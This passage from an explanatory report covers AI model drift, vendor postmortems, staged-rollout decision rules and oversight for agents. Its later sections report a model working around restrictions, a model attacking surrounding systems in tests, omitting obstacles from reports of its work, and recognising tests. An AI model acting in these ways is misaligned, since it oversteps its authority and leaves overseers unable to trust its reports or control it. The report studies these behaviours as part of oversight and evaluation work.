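The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was much harder to reproduce. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable next token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The error appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. It also depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

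Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases it to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an evaluation that scores only the final result would record a pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples of the faults.

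Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect this with that day's load balancing change because they had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random degradation. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, that the company had identified the causes.

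An overall score was unlikely to reveal the routing error, as a calculation with invented pass rates shows. Suppose a request has a 90% chance of a correct answer on the right server and a 70% chance on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. An unpaired comparison would need over half a million requests in each round to detect that fall 80% of the time. With 16% misrouted, the pass rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 1,600 requests per round would be enough. Testing the two kinds of server separately would take only about 60 requests to each.

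Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It had also developed evaluations that better distinguished working from broken software, and added a test for unexpected characters. The calculation suggests that the continuous evaluations will be far more sensitive if they record which servers handled each request.

### Postmortems from 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem about complaints it had struggled to explain, this time about Claude Code. Three product changes had caused the problems, including the 100-word limit and the idle-session bug described earlier. The Claude API was unaffected. Anthropic did not say how many users the changes affected.

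Anthropic made the earliest change deliberately. On 4 March 2026 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays, and a message in the program explained the decision to users. Many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. It had misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality that its tests had detected.

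The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

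Engineers did measure the effect of the 100-word limit, but only during an investigation prompted by users' complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a wider set of evaluations than they had before release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use for a while before wider release.

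OpenAI's case from the same month, described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), was a slow trend across several versions. Its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, but no evaluation score had dropped. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

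ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found the cause by breaking down the mentions by user setting. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality had favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model outputs as training material.

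OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often, although it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming agent, to suppress the mentions. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a more damaging habit could spread in the same way from one kind of training to the rest of a model's behaviour.

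In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex Team (2025) examined users' complaints that Codex was getting worse. They attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of which came from new features such as automatic condensing of long conversations. They found no single major problem that would explain a consistent decline.

### A reversal in ChatGPT-5's long conversations

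Outside researchers can also detect a change by repeating a published test. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking in long conversations. They used 14 opening messages from an existing test, SpiralBench. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and the other four covered subjects such as AI consciousness. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusions but was not supposed to start them.

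The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API, which other software uses to connect to the models. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which produced 1,120 replies. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The researchers added up the ratings in each reply, then averaged the totals over the turns and then over the conversations. The table gives the results from the human markers.

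| Version tested | Harmful behaviour per turn | Helpful behaviour per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The team ran its API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with SpiralBench's original mid-August results for the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, under the same API name, it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful.

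The comparison between months uses only the GPT-5 judge's marks, so a change in the judge could have produced the reversal. That is unlikely, because GPT-4o's API results were about the same in both months. This is also evidence against a general change in the simulated user or the testing software.

The size of the change is much less certain. Each version had only 14 conversations per month, and the researchers did not report repeating the test on an unchanged version to see how much its results normally vary. Kaplan notes that the study does not state the smallest change it could reliably detect. The two human markers agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on total harmful and helpful behaviour. The simulated user may not resemble real ones, and many real conversations are much longer. The August data came only from the API. In October, GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was far more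 intense through the API than on the website, so the reversal may not match what ChatGPT's users experienced.

An average over 20 turns can also hide when a behaviour occurs. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 did so more towards the end. A test of only the first few turns would therefore have overstated how often GPT-4o suggested outside help later in the conversation.

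The API name gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 was currently used in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's documentation, so the model behind it could change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the October one. On conversations about emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the figures do not show how much ordinary conversations improved.

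This update probably explains the reversal, but Kirgis and colleagues do not mention it, and "early October" could mean that they tested before it. They conclude that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught", because a company may deploy something different the next day. That goes too far, since repeating the test detected this change, which was an improvement. The result does show that a single test of a model name ending in "latest" soon goes out of date.

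### What might have caught the changes earlier

Developers began most of their investigations because of people's complaints or impressions, then used metrics to help find the cause. The clearest exception is the GPT-5 reversal, which researchers found by comparing test scores. The last column of the table is inference, but Anthropic did try two other methods afterwards. A code review by Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug, and broader evaluations detected the effect of the 100-word limit.

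| Change | What revealed it | Time until the first fix | Possible earlier signal (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | User feedback and internal monitoring | 3 days to the prompt edit | A separate sycophancy score before release |
| Anthropic's routing error | Investigation after user reports | 30 days | The same prompts sent to each group of servers |
| Anthropic's two token faults | Investigation after user reports | 8 to 10 days | A check for unexpected characters, and comparison with a slower exact method |
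| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | User complaints | 34 days | A gradual rollout with questions to users about quality |
| Claude Code's idle-session bug | Investigation after user reports | 15 days | A test that resumes an idle session, and a chart of cost per session |
| Claude Code's 100-word limit | Broader evaluations | 4 days | The same evaluations before release |
| OpenAI's goblins | Users and a researcher | About 4 months | Word counts compared with a fixed early version |
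| GPT-5's long conversations | A repeated benchmark | Not applicable | More frequent repeats, to date the change |

The idle-session bug also made requests more expensive, because it prevented Anthropic from reusing stored text. The company believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The suggested CUSUM chart of cost per session might therefore have raised an alarm even though the quality tests did not, but Anthropic has not published the data needed to check.

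The general tests for silent updates would have been less useful to the developers. A log-probability test would very likely have detected the new GPT-4o immediately, but OpenAI already knew it had changed the model and needed to know whether the change was harmful. Customers who had not heard about an update could have used the alarm as a reason to run their own evaluation suites.

A sycophancy score or a count of goblin mentions would have helped only if someone had thought to include it. An adaptive monitor like the one Zhou and colleagues tested on restaurant reviews might have learned to detect flattery by itself, though nobody has tried it on these cases. More simply, people could read old and new replies side by side, without knowing which is which, and describe any differences. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar, but the company gave their impressions too little weight.

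The published cases are a selected sample. A company that catches a fault before release has little reason to write a postmortem about it, so these cases probably exaggerate how often people notice drift before it shows up in metrics. The sample also omits faults that nobody noticed. All the developers' reports here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have millions of users who discuss their products in public.

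A smaller operator can rely less on complaints. Some customers will object if the hypothetical refund agent starts refusing valid claims, but customers whose invalid claims are paid have no reason to report it, so the shop will need its own tests or records to detect those payments.

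## Using the evidence to widen, hold or reverse a rollout

Evidence of drift is most useful in a staged rollout if the operator has decided beforehand how to act on it. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to choose at the time between good test figures and its testers' doubts. An operator can make that choice in advance by setting a promotion gate, the evidence a system must produce before it moves to a wider stage or gains authority (permission to do more in the systems it can reach). If the evidence falls short, the operator holds the rollout at its current stage or reverses it with a rollback to an earlier version or a narrower stage.

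### Forms of staging

In shadow running, the new system receives copies of live requests, and the operator records its responses without acting on them. The invented refund agent could run like this for a month while staff decided every claim. The shop would learn how often the agent and the staff disagreed on real requests, at no risk to customers. But it would not learn how customers would react to the agent's replies, because they would see only the staff's.

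A canary release gives the new version a small share of live traffic, which the operator then increases in percentage steps. The operator can also limit who uses the system, or which tools and other systems it can reach. For example, Abbas and colleagues suggest that an assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before paying the refund.

| Form | Example for the refund agent | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
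|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Decides on copies of requests | Disagreements with staff, unexpected kinds of request | Customers' reactions, faults in real payments |
| Canary release | Handles 1% of customers, chosen at random | Common faults and their effect on customers | Rare harms, problems under heavy load |
| Percentage steps | Handles 5%, then 25%, then 100% | Load problems, less common faults, effects of growing memory | Harms that take months to appear |
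| Limits on users | Serves staff and regular customers first | Detailed reports from people willing to give them | Behaviour with strangers and fraudsters |
| Limits on tools or systems | Pays no more than $20 | The quality of decisions, at a low cost per mistake | Mistakes that only larger payments make possible or attract |

Operators often combine these forms, and a later section describes a phased rollout by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It helps to change only one limit at a time. If the shop raised the agent's traffic and its refund limit on the same day and errors then rose, the shop would not know which change caused the increase.

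### Testing a new version on live traffic

Software companies used canary releases before AI agents existed. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, who worked at Netflix, describe its method in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new version of its software and others to the existing version, and compares the two groups over the same period. A busy evening affects both groups, so a difference between them is probably due to the software. The refund shop could compare two versions of its agent this way, even during its Christmas sale.

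The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise, a customer refused by one version could apply again and reach the other. The streaming tests in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) also assign versions by device.

Netflix's developers used to repeat ordinary significance tests as results came in, which can cause false alarms. Lindon and colleagues replaced these tests with confidence sequences and two stopping rules. The test rejects the new version as soon as the data show that it is worse, and accepts it as soon as they show that any worsening is smaller than a tolerance, τ, which the developers choose beforehand. Until one of these happens, data collection continues. In a staged rollout, rejection corresponds to reversing, acceptance to widening, and continued data collection to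 holding.

The method also compares whole distributions, not just averages. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. Two versions could have the same average delay even if one of them produced more very long waits. The new version therefore has to satisfy

*F*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*) ≥ *F*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) for every *x*

where *F*(*x*) is the share of delays no longer than *x*. If *x* is the size of a refund, the same condition would detect an agent that makes a few excessive payments and offsets them with many slightly smaller ones.

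In one Netflix release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the delay. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose to publish these two examples, and the speed of detection depended on its enormous traffic. To show that the share of refunds above any given amount differed by less than 10 percentage points between two versions, the refund shop would need about 3,500 refunds from each version for a single look, by Lindon and colleagues' formulas. Continuous monitoring would need up to about 13,000 from each, which would take 52 days at 250 refunds a day per version.

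Regression adjustment can shorten the wait by removing variation that other information can predict. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* reports that it made canary tests faster. The shop could adjust for item price, which explains much of the variation in refunds.

Counts of rare events such as complaints need a different method if their rate changes during a long test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for counts. If each version serves half the customers and they work equally well, a complaint is equally likely to come from either group at any hour. The shop can therefore test whether the complaints split evenly, without modelling how busy it is.

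### A decision rule for the refund agent

Suppose the invented shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day. It plans to give the agent 5% of them, then 25%, then all of them, with a limit of $20 per refund. Only then will it raise the limit to $50. This order keeps each mistake cheap while the shop learns how common mistakes are. Before the first stage begins, it writes down this rule:

| Evidence | Decision |
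|---|---|
| A confirmed severe event | Stop payments at once and return to shadow running |
| The whole 95% interval for the fall in pass rate is above 5 points | Go back one stage |
| The interval includes 5 points | Hold and test more scenarios |
| The CUSUM for unauthorised refunds reaches 5 | Hold and investigate, then go back one stage if nobody finds the cause within two weeks |
| Fewer than 3,000 live requests or less than four weeks at this stage | Hold |
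| None of the above | Move to the next stage |

If several rows apply, the shop follows the highest one.

The 5 points in the rule are a non-inferiority margin, the largest decline the shop will accept. At full traffic, a 5-point fall would mean 100 more mistakes a day. The shop can accept this because most of its agent's mistakes are valid claims sent unnecessarily to staff, who used to handle all 2,000 requests. If most mistakes were wrongful refusals, the shop would need a smaller margin. It has to set the margin before the results arrive, because afterwards it is easy to justify a number that lets the rollout continue.

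A non-inferiority test and a significance test can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier example, when 13 scenarios newly failed and 3 newly passed, the agent was significantly worse but still met the margin, because the interval ended at a fall of 4.4 points. With 30 new failures and 20 new passes, the change was not significant, but the agent missed the margin because the interval reached a fall of 6 points.

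The shop also needs enough scenarios to give an unchanged agent a good chance of passing. For an 80% chance, it needs about

*n* = *d*(2.8/δ)²

scenarios, where δ is the margin and *d* is the share of scenarios whose result changes by chance between rounds. If *d* is 12.5%, a margin of 5 points takes about 390 scenarios and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,090. With the 400 scenarios it has, the shop would still hold an unchanged agent about one time in five. Running each scenario several times and averaging the results would make this less common.

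The margin could become meaningless if the shop compares each stage with the previous one instead of the original baseline, because the agent could then lose 4 points at every promotion. The same could happen if the shop repeats a failed test until the agent passes. An agent that has declined by exactly 5 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 10% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. After a hold, the shop should combine the new results with the old ones or use a confidence sequence, unless it has changed the agent.

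The four-week minimum allows time for problems that are slow to appear or occur only periodically. At the 25% stage, the agent would handle the minimum of 3,000 requests in six days, but customers may take weeks to dispute a decision, and some faults appear only at certain times of the week or month. Harmful notes can also take time to build up in an agent's memory, as in the simulated customer service that collapsed at round 60.

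The hard stop covers events that a good average should never excuse, such as disclosing another customer's personal data or paying above the limit. Abbas and colleagues separate failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from those that can only be ranked by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive data. An operator can weigh the first kind against the system's benefits. For each severe kind *k*, they instead set a limit on its probability:

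*p*ₖ ≤ εₖ

Useful work cannot compensate for exceeding the limit. They also argue that the operator should not set these limits alone, because looser limits make its own system look more acceptable.

The shop stops after one severe event because the same fault could recur within hours, and someone can examine the event to find out how it happened. A single event is weak evidence about *p*ₖ, so stopping doesn't mean the shop has proved that the rate is too high. A program should stop payments as soon as it detects a possible severe event, and staff can restart them if it was a false alarm.

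Finally, the shop has to know that its rollback works, although rolling back can't recover refunds that customers have already spent. If the agent's memory caused the drift, restoring the old prompt is not enough, so the shop needs dated copies of the memory as well as the prompt, tools and settings. If the provider has updated a hosted model without notice, the earlier version may no longer exist, and the only fallback may be another model or the staff. At full traffic, falling back on staff would require enough people to handle 2,000 requests a day. The shop should rehearse the rollback before each promotion and then run the evaluation suite to check that the old results return.

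Chishti and colleagues list less drastic responses to a failed gate, including rewriting the prompt, changing the workflow around the model and switching to a fallback, followed by more tests. These responses suit a hold, when the agent is still performing acceptably and the shop has time to look for the cause.

### When performance is acceptable but getting worse

A rule based only on the latest level will sometimes promote a system while its behaviour is getting worse. Suppose the agent has spent seven weeks at the 25% stage and its unauthorised refunds have risen from 2% to 3.75%, as in the invented series from the section on trends. The latest figure is still below the 4% that the shop was worried about.

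The overall pass rate also looks acceptable. If 12 scenarios newly failed and 5 newly passed, the rate has fallen by 1.75 points, with a 95% interval from an improvement of 0.3 points to a fall of 3.8, so the agent meets the 5-point margin. It has also handled more than 3,000 requests without a severe event. It fails only the trend condition, because the CUSUM has reached 5.55.

The shop decides to hold. Widening would make sense only if the increase were about to stop, and the shop has no reason to expect that until it knows the cause. Reversing immediately would also be premature, because the current level is tolerable and the CUSUM sometimes gives false alarms.

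If live requests resemble the suite, holding at the 25% stage costs the shop up to $175 a day, because the increase produces about 9 more unauthorised refunds daily. At full traffic, the same increase would produce 35 a day and cost up to $700, and more if the trend continued. The shop can afford two weeks at $175 a day to investigate, but holding indefinitely would mean accepting the decline, so the rule limits a hold to two weeks.

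A pause is justified once the CUSUM shows that the failure rate has probably risen. The trend condition could also use a forecast, such as the week in which the rate would pass 4%, but a forecast from seven noisy weeks would be very uncertain, and the increase may be a single jump that has already ended.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

A clean record at an early stage is much weaker evidence about rare harms than it appears. If severe failures occur independently at a constant rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

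(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent takes 3,000 actions with no severe failure, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. At that rate, the agent would average 100 severe failures over its next 100,000 actions, which would take 50 days at full traffic. The true rate could also be zero, because the clean record is consistent with either rate.

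The table applies the rule to each stage of the invented rollout, counting one action per request.

| Stage | Actions in the minimum stay | Upper bound if there are no severe failures | Average failures in 100,000 actions at that bound | Chance of seeing any failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of requests | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 25% of requests | 14,000 | 0.021% | 21 | 75% |
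| 100% of requests | 56,000 | 0.005% | 5 | Over 99% |

A failure that happens once in 10,000 actions would occur about every five days at full traffic, but the first stage would probably miss it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 actions without a failure. That would take more than eight years at the first stage and 150 days at full traffic. Limits like those of Abbas and colleagues can therefore be impossible to verify before the wide release they are supposed to govern.

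The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every severe failure. If it detects only one in ten, the bound after 3,000 actions rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the agent changes during the stage, for example through a silent update, only the actions since the change count as evidence about the current version.

Targeted tests can help because they concentrate the difficult cases. Suppose 1% of live requests are attempts at fraud. The first stage would contain about 30 of them, and if the agent handled all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for fraud would still be about 10%. If the shop wrote 300 independent fraud scenarios and the agent handled them all correctly, the bound would be 1%. But real fraudsters may use tricks the shop hasn't thought of. Limits on the agent's authority offer protection that doesn't depend on an estimate of its failure rate. If the payment system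 enforces a $20 limit, no single payment can lose more than $20, however often the agent is wrong.

### Unrepresentative early users

Early stages also provide little evidence about people who are not in them. Staff and volunteers usually know more about the system than ordinary users, and they may forgive its mistakes or work around them. A random sample of users avoids this problem, but it represents only the people using the service at the time. Fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles 5% of requests, then share a successful trick once it handles all of them.

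A developer may also have commercial reasons for choosing its early users. In November 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6.2. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026), paying subscribers and business customers received it first, and OpenAI gave no date for users of the free and cheapest plans. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 followed its safety rules for conversations with teenagers 91–94% of the time, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6. Teenagers probably use mostly free accounts, in which case the first stage would provide little evidence about whether that improvement holds in real conversations.

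Even a random sample can contain too few requests from a small group. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Spanish, a sample of 3,000 requests includes about 60 from them. If the system makes no errors in the whole sample, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for all customers but about 5% for those who write in Spanish. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe harm should hold for every affected group, not only on average. To meet that standard, the shop would have to test more Spanish requests than a random sample provides, or have its staff handle those customers' requests for longer.

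### OpenAI's release decisions

In the cases below, OpenAI's public explanations cite incidents, a capability threshold and disappointing test results, but not a trend over several evaluations.

An early example of staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text on a large scale, so it first published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It based the decision to release the full version on the passage of time, outside research and its own judgement, without a numerical threshold or a measured trend. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases because anyone could copy the published weights.

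OpenAI paused a newer model, designed to work by itself for hours, days or even weeks, after incidents involving the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goals. The company's existing evaluations had not detected this behaviour. Its safety controls examined one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

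OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

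The shop's rule would also have led to a hard stop, followed by a return to a narrow stage. The evidence for restoring access is harder to assess. OpenAI does not say how many cases it replayed or how many sessions there have been since, so outsiders cannot apply the rule of three. It also notes that the model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay, so a case that ends well does not prove that the safeguards work.

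OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means, for example, that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This was the main reason OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. An incident involving other OpenAI models also contributed, as it led the company to pause some training for two weeks.

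OpenAI staged its September 2026 release of Astra by user and by function. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access first, followed over the next few days by paying ChatGPT users and API customers. OpenAI initially restricted the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. This let other users have the model without its most dangerous functions.

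Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests. If there were 100 independent tests, Astra's true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 3%. *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, gives Sol's rate as 48% on a similarly described test, so the figure may depend on details of the set-up.

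OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its public release. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, attributes the decision to internal testing. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. This most resembles a threshold decision, in which a model fails to reach a required standard, although the public explanation did not include a number.

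OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model's safety training had become easier to get round, and responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. Under the shop's rule, declines like these would put the rollout on hold until OpenAI had shown that each was within a margin fixed in advance. OpenAI may have applied such margins, but an outsider would have to see them to judge why reporting problems helped to stop GPT-6.1 but did not stop GPT-6.2.

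The model also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A slower rollout would have given OpenAI more time to check its test results against real use. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale only two weeks after restricting a model with comparable cyber capabilities to vetted security teams.

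## Adjusting human oversight to an agent's record

The rollout rule sets how many requests the refund agent handles, but not whether a person checks its work. Progressive oversight covers that by adjusting human supervision and an agent's permissions to its risk and record. The invented shop could give the agent every request and have staff approve each payment, or give it 5% of requests and let it pay without approval. The refund limit is part of both staged rollout and progressive oversight, because raising it exposes the shop to larger losses and gives the agent more authority.

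Authority is also different from autonomy, which is how far an agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy but low authority. A refund agent that follows a fixed checklist and can pay out $5,000 would have low autonomy but high authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can keep a very capable agent under close supervision.

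### Levels of oversight

Under the closest form of supervision, a member of staff must approve each action the agent proposes, such as a refund, before it takes effect. This prevents any mistake that the reviewer notices, but checking 2,000 requests a day at one minute each would take about 33 hours of staff time. A reviewer who sees one action at a time can also miss a harmful combination, such as three acceptable-looking refunds of $40 on the same $60 order. One interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore links each proposed action to the earlier ones and shows their combined consequences.

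When an agent needs approval only at critical steps, it handles routine cases alone and pauses for a person to approve the rest. The shop might require approval for refunds above $50 or for payments to a new bank account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends choosing these steps by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It cites OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to anticipate which steps will be critical.

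Monitoring with the power to intervene is the loosest of the three. The agent acts without asking, and a person or another program watches and can pause, redirect or stop it. This works only if there is time to step in or a way to undo the damage. For example, the shop could hold every payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because what matters is whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

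### The argument for earned autonomy

The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The appeal is that staff can spend their limited attention on the agents and tasks that need it most. But the argument depends on four premises:

1. The operator has measured the agent's record accurately.
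2. The agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The new tasks resemble the old ones.
4. People can catch and reverse the errors that remain.

A mistake that nobody notices counts as a success in the agent's record. An agent might also behave better when it can tell that somebody will check its work. The evidence that models do this in tests is mixed, as an earlier section explained, but a record built up under full approval covers only supervised behaviour. The shop can deal with much of this by having an experienced employee recheck a random sample of completed refunds. It can also let a random share of small payments through without prior approval, without telling the agent which ones, and check them afterwards. Doing the same with large payments would be expensive, because the shop would find mistakes only after the money had been sent.

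Even an accurate record supports a weaker prediction than most people expect. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how far a period without accidents justifies further operation of a self-driving vehicle, using the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the operator's initial confidence. If an operator has seen 10,000 trips without an accident and wants to be 95% confident that the next 10,000 will also be free of accidents, they must have been 82% confident at the start that the vehicle had no faults that could cause one. To be equally confident about the next 50,000 trips, they must have started with 92% confidence. Most of the confidence therefore comes from design and testing before the record began. A refund agent that fails some of its test scenarios has faults, so its operator can't use this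 version of the method to promise that it will make no mistakes.

The record can still support a more modest claim, such as a low error rate, and it can justify a short extension while the operator collects more evidence. Bishop and colleagues also show why the operator should not increase exposure too quickly during the extension. A record that supports five more years of operation for a fixed number of vehicles supports only about one and a half years if the number grows steadily, because a larger fleet reaches the same total amount of operation sooner.

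A model update breaks the link between past and future more directly, because the system that earned the record no longer exists. The agent shouldn't keep its permissions just because it has the same name, but its old record may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's winter record should count in summer. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work. For the shop, the calculation suggests giving a new model version some credit only if the evaluation suite shows that it is probably no worse than the old one.

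The assumption that new tasks resemble old ones is weakest when the agent gains authority, because greater authority often involves new kinds of action. A thousand correct refunds are no evidence that the agent can safely change a customer's address. The best response is to keep a separate record for each kind of action and extend authority in small steps, so that each new task resembles one the agent has already done. Someone still has to judge which differences matter, and the refund example below shows that changing even one number can make the tasks quite different.

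Errors become harder to catch and reverse as oversight loosens. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) points out that greater autonomy makes human control less direct and failures harder to contain, and contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where people can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. A good record is also weak evidence about rare, irreversible harm, as the rule of three implies. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as the average American driver.

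A defender of earned autonomy can reply that irreversible actions should always need approval or stay under a fixed limit, whatever the agent's record. This may restrict agents little in some fields. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions on its API are irreversible. But that estimate relies on Claude, which had limited context, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Refunds are harder to undo, so the shop's realistic options are to delay payments or limit their size.

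### From $50 refunds to $5,000
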